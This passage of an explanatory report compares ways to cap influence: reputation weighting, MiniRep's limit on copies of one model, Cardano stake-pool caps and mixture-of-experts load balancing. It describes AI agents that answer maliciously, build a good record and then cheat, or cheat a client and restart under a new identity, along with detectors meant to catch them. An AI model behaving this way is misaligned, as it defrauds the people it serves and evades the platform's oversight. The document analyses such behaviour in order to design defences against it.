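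- **Decay** makes inactive agents lose influence. But it does not lower the reputation score, so by the formula an inactive agent's vote counts as much as before.
- **The participation bonus** gives agents another way to earn reputation. But newcomers may not review, so they can't earn it, and Johnson acknowledges that agents with more computing power can participate more often.
- **The weight cap** limits every individual account. Johnson acknowledges that an operator can get around it by spreading influence over several identities.

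New accounts get only the minimum weight, which slows down an operator who creates many accounts to gain influence. If the maximum weight is 20 times the minimum, the operator needs 20 new accounts to match one agent at the cap. Johnson notes that a program can create thousands of agents at almost no cost, and recommends limits on registration, fees for operators and checks for coordinated behavior.

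In a simulation with 100 agents of seven fixed types, none of them LLMs, the Gini coefficient of reputation was 0.105 under the full protocol. It was 0.107 with simple majority voting and 0.103 when the system accepted everything, so the protocol does not explain the low inequality. Johnson did not test the weight cap separately. The closest test removed a "farming cap" on reputation gains. Without it, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.124 and the share of accepted entries that were good rose from 82.6 to 83.8 per cent, so the farming cap slightly reduced both inequality and accuracy.

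The tightest possible vote cap gives everyone an equal vote, regardless of reputation. This lowered the share of good entries by 3.2 percentage points, and by 6.9 points when only a quarter of the agents were honest. Johnson also replayed real ratings from Community Notes, the system in which users of X rate notes attached to posts. With 5 to 15 ratings per note, the full protocol matched the official decision on 99.5 per cent of notes, compared with 98.0 per cent for equal votes. With more than 200 ratings, equal votes did better, matching 98.2 per cent compared with 95.0 per cent for the full protocol. These gaps are only about three notes and seven notes, but they are in the expected direction, since a good judge's extra weight matters less when many others vote.

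### Limiting copies of one model

The system described by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, caps the joint weight of agents that share a model. Ten agents answer the same question, up to three of them maliciously, and the system combines seven of the answers. For m agents on one model, the joint weight can be at most

(largest weight in the group) × [1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1)]

Three equal copies therefore count for at most 1.11 times as much as one, and it takes 59 copies to count double. If each agent's weight in the earlier example is proportional to its accuracy, the limit reduces the four copies' combined weight from 2.8 to 0.81. This is below the best agent's 0.9, so the best agent prevails and accuracy returns to 90 per cent.

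MiniRep also lets current evidence override past reputation. It scores each answer on how well it agrees with the others and on the judgement of a small language model trained to recognise correct answers. A detector looks for signs of manipulation. The system then multiplies the agent's past weight by

e^[3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk]

An answer whose quality is 0.2 above the median raises the agent's weight by 82 per cent if its risk is zero. If the detector blocks an answer, the risk term and a further penalty cut the weight to less than a hundred-thousandth of its previous value. An agent that behaves well for 30 tasks and then starts to cheat therefore can't rely on its record, provided the detector catches the cheating.

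The researchers compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including equal votes and four reputation systems, on 100 tasks of each kind. The table gives average scores in per cent, with the best of the other methods chosen separately for each column.

| Task | No attack: best other method | No attack: MiniRep | Under attack: best other method | Under attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.3 | 66.8 | 54.4 | 62.0 |
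| Python programming | 79.5 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
| Emotion labels, all correct | 21.5 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 21.2 |
| Emotion labels, partial credit | 36.4 | 34.4 | 34.9 | 33.9 |

MiniRep's clear gain is in mathematics, where it beat every other method in 84 of 112 attack conditions. Its lead was about the same with and without attackers, so much of it probably comes from checking the answers. The lead disappeared when all the agents ran on weaker models.

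Zhang and colleagues compared complete systems, so the results do not show how much the limit on copies contributed. Applying the limit also requires knowing which model each agent runs on. An operator could misreport this, or run its agents on several models to avoid the limit.

### Caps on stake pools

Cryptocurrency networks show what happens when operators can profit from splitting. In a proof-of-stake network, participants lock up currency as stake, and those with more stake are more likely to add the next block of transactions and earn the reward. On Cardano, one such network, currency holders can assign their stake to a pool, whose operator adds blocks and shares the rewards.

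*Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (2018) proposed that a pool's reward rise with its stake up to a limit and then stay flat. A pool at twice the limit earns no more than one at the limit, so its members get half as much per coin and have a reason to leave. Cardano has used this scheme since July 2020, according to *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024). The designers foresaw that operators might open several pools. The University of Edinburgh's *pool splitting behaviour and equilibrium properties in cardano rewards scheme* (2022) explains that a bonus for operators who pledge their own money was meant to make one large pool more attractive than several small ones.

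The cap restrains individual pools, but an operator can exceed it by running several. Henin (2026), in *Where stake concentrates across the pool population*, analysed data up to April 2026. The limit was 77 million ada, Cardano's currency, or about 0.36 per cent of the stake in pools large enough to produce blocks reliably. Pools lost few rewards by exceeding it. Yet 83 identified operators held 76.7 per cent of that stake through 449 pools. The five largest operators held 25.7 per cent, an average of 14 times the limit each.

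The pledge bonus did little to prevent this. It paid at most 0.68 per cent a year on the pledged money, while anyone could earn 2.3 per cent by assigning stake to a pool. Of the 48 operators large enough to fill a pool to the limit, 42 pledged almost nothing. Ten of these were exchanges or institutional services, which can't pledge their customers' money.

Henin (2026), in *The four game player populations of Cardano's reward pipeline*, counted 23 operators with many pools in the network's early days and 85 in April 2026. The share of stake held by operators with a single pool fell from a peak of 39.1 per cent to 24.4 per cent. This does not show that the cap caused the concentration, because exchanges would hold their customers' ada anyway and there is no version of Cardano without the cap for comparison.

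Ethereum, a larger proof-of-stake network, used to count at most 32 units of its currency per identity, so an operator with 2,048 units ran 64 identities. *Effective-Balance Design in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes how the network has since raised the maximum to 2,048, which lets large operators merge their identities.

A proposed change to Cardano's rules would remove the benefit of splitting stake across several pools. A pool would earn rewards on at most 100 times its operator's pledge, and the existing limit would still apply (Henin, 2026). An operator who pledges 500,000 ada could earn rewards on up to 50 million ada in one pool, or on 25 million in each of two. Opening more pools would not raise the total, because the operator can't pledge the same money twice.

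### Load balancing inside one model

Splitting is not a problem in mixture-of-experts models because the developer controls everything the cap applies to. Such a model is one neural network with many sub-networks called experts, which are not agents and have no goals or identities of their own. For each token (a word or part of a word), a router scores the experts and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones.

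In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may send most tokens to a few experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that the neglected experts then get too little training. Like an agent that gets no practice because nobody hires it, these experts can become even less useful to the router.

The older remedy is a penalty for uneven use, added to the objective that the model learns to minimise. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) cites Shazeer and colleagues (2017) for this approach. A common later form of the penalty is proportional to

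N × Σ f_i × P_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is expert i's share of the tokens and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts, this equals 1 when use is even and 4 when one expert gets everything.

Some models also put a hard cap on each expert's share of tokens. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) gives twice an even share as a common limit. With ten experts and one expert per token, each expert can take at most 20 per cent of the tokens. Tokens above the limit go to the next-best expert or skip the experts. At least half of the total capacity stays unused, yet some experts may still overflow.

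A newer method adjusts the router's choices directly, and *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes a version without a hard cap. The router adds a bias to each expert's score when it selects experts. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overused experts by a small amount, u, and raises the bias of underused ones by u. Suppose a token scores 0.70 with an overused expert and 0.65 with an underused one. At u = 0.001, the gap closes after 25 steps, and similar tokens then start going to the second expert.

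This method quickly evened out the load in the experiments in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers*. Developers can also combine it with the older penalty. *Slicing and Dicing* reports that DeepSeek's researchers got worse results with the bias alone than with the bias and a weak penalty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a model trained with the bias and a relatively strong penalty, which was meant to keep the load even on data unlike its original training data.

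Balancing has a drawback here too, because too strong a penalty interferes with what the model is supposed to learn. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the hardware runs best with an even load, while specialised experts may need an uneven one.

### What a cap needs in order to hold

Unlike an expert, an AI agent's operator can usually register again under another name, as Moltbook showed. To cap an operator's influence, a platform needs to know which accounts that operator runs or make extra accounts unprofitable.

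Common ownership is hard to detect from a platform's own records. On Cardano, the network's ownership data revealed only four of the 85 operators running several pools. Investigators found the others through clues such as pool names and shared servers. Operators who keep their pools fully separate remain hidden. Verifying the person or company behind each account would be more reliable, but would exclude operators who want to stay anonymous.

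A flat registration fee does not solve the problem of operators evading a cap by opening extra accounts. Suppose a market pays agents $1,000 a month in total and caps each account at $200. A fee of $10 a month would hardly discourage a dominant operator from opening four more accounts. A fee of $200 would discourage it, but would also exclude an honest newcomer who earns $20 a month.

Cheap identities also weaken reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat a client, abandon its identity and start again under a new one. Suppose the agent's reputation earns it an extra $100 a week, and a new identity would earn nothing extra for ten weeks before catching up. Ignoring the cost of the new identity, cheating is profitable if the agent can take more than $1,000 at a time. A better reputation raises the cost of starting again, but it also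 attracts larger jobs, which give the agent more to take. The model is theoretical and does not measure how often real agents or their operators do this.

Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. This makes cheating less attractive but also makes honest work more expensive. If a platform also made each account's cap proportional to its deposit, an operator would gain nothing by splitting into several accounts, as in the Cardano proposal. But richer operators would then have higher caps, and could raise those caps further by depositing their earnings.
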